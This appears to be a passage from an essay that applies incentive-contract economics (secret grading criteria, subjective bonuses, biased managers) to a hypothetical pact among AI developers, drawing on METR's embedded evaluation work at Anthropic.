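Suppose a pact covers tests for help with cyberattacks and tests for help with biological weapons, and Alder has 10 units of effort for both. Its engineers find the cyber tests slightly easier, so if the pact pays the same for each kind, they do only cyber tests. Now suppose the evaluators secretly toss a coin and pay 1 per unit for only one kind. Dividing the effort equally guarantees a payment of 5, while doing only cyber tests brings either 10 or nothing. A developer that dislikes risk will divide its effort. One that does not mind risk gets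 the same average payment either way, so it will still do only the easier tests.

This weakness is serious when the agents are large AI developers, which routinely take big risks. Ederer and colleagues also consider a principal who chooses the weights after seeing the results, and who therefore puts more weight on the poorer one to save money. If the evaluators paid only for the poorer result, Alder would earn zero by running only cyber tests and 5 by splitting its work equally, whatever its attitude to risk. Members could announce that they will pay for the lower of the two scores, so they would not need secrecy.

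Ederer and colleagues find that secrecy works best when the principal badly needs both duties done, the agent only slightly prefers one of them, and the errors in the measures are small or move together. Because both duties must be measurable, secrecy can spread Alder's effort across hazards that evaluators know how to test, but it cannot reward a search for hazards that nobody has listed.

According to the newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the auditing organisation AVERI has tried hidden criteria on Google's Gemini. It tested the model on questions that Google never saw, using a method that also hid the model's weights from AVERI. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the run. It gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score.

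Keeping the grading criteria secret could make members of a pact distrust one another. If Alder received a low grade, it could not check whether the questions were fair, and if Birch received a high one, Alder might suspect a leak. An employee who distrusts a secret bonus scheme can complain to the employer or leave, but a developer that distrusts its rivals could use that as an excuse to break its own promises. The members could have the evaluators seal the criteria before the year begins and publish them after grading, so that Alder could confirm that nobody had changed them. The evaluators would then have to write new criteria every year, because the old ones would be public.

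### Judgement in place of formulas

Experienced researchers can often tell whether a search is imaginative even when they cannot quantify it. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies a firm that pays a worker partly by a formula based on a flawed objective measure and partly through a bonus based on its own judgement of what the worker contributed. No court can enforce the bonus, so the worker trusts it only if breaking the promise would cost the firm more in later years than it would save now.

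The formula and the bonus can support each other. The bonus rewards work the formula misses, and the formula lets the firm promise a smaller bonus, which the firm is less tempted to withhold.

However, a good objective measure can make the informal promise unworkable. Suppose Alder's safety work is worth 2 a year to Birch and costs Alder 1. Alder pays a fee of 1 to join, and Birch promises to pay 2 at the end of each year if it judges the work good, so Birch keeps the whole surplus of 1. If Birch ever breaks its promise, the two will rely on the objective measure alone. The pact has an 80% chance of surviving each year, so Birch can expect it to last four more years on average.

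If the objective measure alone would achieve half of the surplus, Birch saves 2 now by breaking its promise and loses 0.5 a year, or 2 in total, so it has just enough reason to pay. If the measure improves and would achieve 80% of the surplus, Birch loses only 0.8 in total, and Alder will not believe the promise. A smaller bonus does not help, because it also adds less surplus, so Birch has less to lose by breaking its promise. The pact's members have to fall back on the formula and get 80% of the possible surplus instead of all of it, although their measure has improved.

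Better disclosures of computing use could weaken the cooperation that developers now maintain informally. Members could prevent this by agreeing that a broken promise also ends the payments under the formula. But this threat may not be believable, because both sides would gain by restoring the formula after a promise was broken.

Birch is also a poor judge, because it saves money by finding fault with Alder and benefits commercially if Alder has to divert staff to answer criticism. An outside evaluator who does not pay the bonus has neither motive.

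### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei's September 2026 commitment to embed evaluators is the closest thing to such a judge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It said that evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

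Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR had less freedom under its earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto that review entirely, although it made no redactions.

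The first large test of deep access came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at around twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

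Access let METR correct the impression left by a published report. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

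In May, METR (2026) had also found weaknesses in an earlier Anthropic report, from February. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from an Anthropic model automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. An agreement that rewarded developers for each published report would still have rewarded this one in full.

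The November assessment also exposed the main difficulty, which is confidentiality. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could describe the important redactions but not show the redacted material. This problem would be worse in a pact than it is for the public, because the members who must accept the verdict are other developers, and Alder has more reason to hide the evidence from Birch than from anyone else.

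A British parliamentary committee is trying to get around the same obstacle, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. In a letter of December 4, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Members of a pact could agree in advance on a similar arrangement, in which a second evaluator sworn to secrecy reads the full evidence and confirms or disputes the first evaluator's judgement.

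An evaluator may also be too lenient. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. However, companies have given it access and free use of their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly.

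No money depended on any of these verdicts, and the November assessment concerned the speed of research, not the search for failures. That assessment is good evidence that outsiders can form a useful judgement inside a developer in under three months. It is much less clear how reliable their judgement would be if $80 million depended on it. A pact could start by having two independent teams of evaluators grade each member's search, with no payment attached, and comparing their grades. If the teams often disagreed, the grades would be too noisy to justify a strong reward.

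### Choosing who decides

Even with separate teams and better audits, somebody at the top of each company still divides chips and staff among the teams. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, study this kind of decision. They find, as Chaigneau and Sahuguet did in their earlier model, that a manager who cares more than the firm does about a poorly measured goal allows a stronger reward for the well-measured one, and that the best reward gets stronger as this bias grows.

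The firm has no easier remedy. A weaker reward would make the manager respond less to what only the manager knows, and also rewarding the poorly measured goal would encourage the manager to improve the measure rather than the goal. The bias works because the manager starts from a preferred split and dislikes moving away from it.

Suppose the members of a pact want Alder to assign about 30% of its safety staff to testing, and more when testing is especially productive. A reward for reports adds 20 percentage points to the testing share in an ordinary year, 10 when tests reveal little and 30 when they reveal a lot.

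| Head of safety | No reward | Unproductive year | Ordinary year | Productive year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers 30% testing | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Prefers 10% testing | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

With the same reward, the head who prefers searching to testing keeps testing at the level the members want on average and still adjusts it from year to year. An employee who believes strongly in searching is therefore a better choice to run a well-paid testing programme than one who is neutral.

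The advantage of a biased manager depends on how unequal the measures are and how much the manager knows. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that a firm should prefer a manager who shares its goals if its measures are useless or perfect, or if the manager has no special knowledge. A manager can also be too biased. If Alder's head of safety wanted no testing at all, the same reward would produce only 20% in an ordinary year.

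A pact could require each member to give one person control of both the testing and search budgets, and to explain any decision to remove that person to the other members. Company culture can have a similar effect, since managers also face pressure to protect a goal from colleagues and public statements of purpose. Members would still struggle to identify the right people. In the model, candidates can signal their preferences through donations, volunteering and past decisions, but under some conditions they exaggerate how much they differ from others.

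A voluntary pact with strong payments for reports might also deter careful developers. In Bénabou and Tirole's model of competition for workers, which Chaigneau and colleagues contrast with their own result, people who care more about the unmeasured task tend to choose weaker rewards for the measured one, because strong rewards would draw them away from work they value. For the same reason, the pact could attract the developers that care least about searching.

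A manager's preferences also matter only if the manager controls the resources. The leaders of OpenAI's dissolved safety team cared about the research but reportedly could not get the chips they had been promised.

Removing the reward later would also be awkward. If the pact stopped paying for reports, Alder's testing would fall to the 10% its head of safety prefers, well below the 30% a neutral head would choose without the reward.
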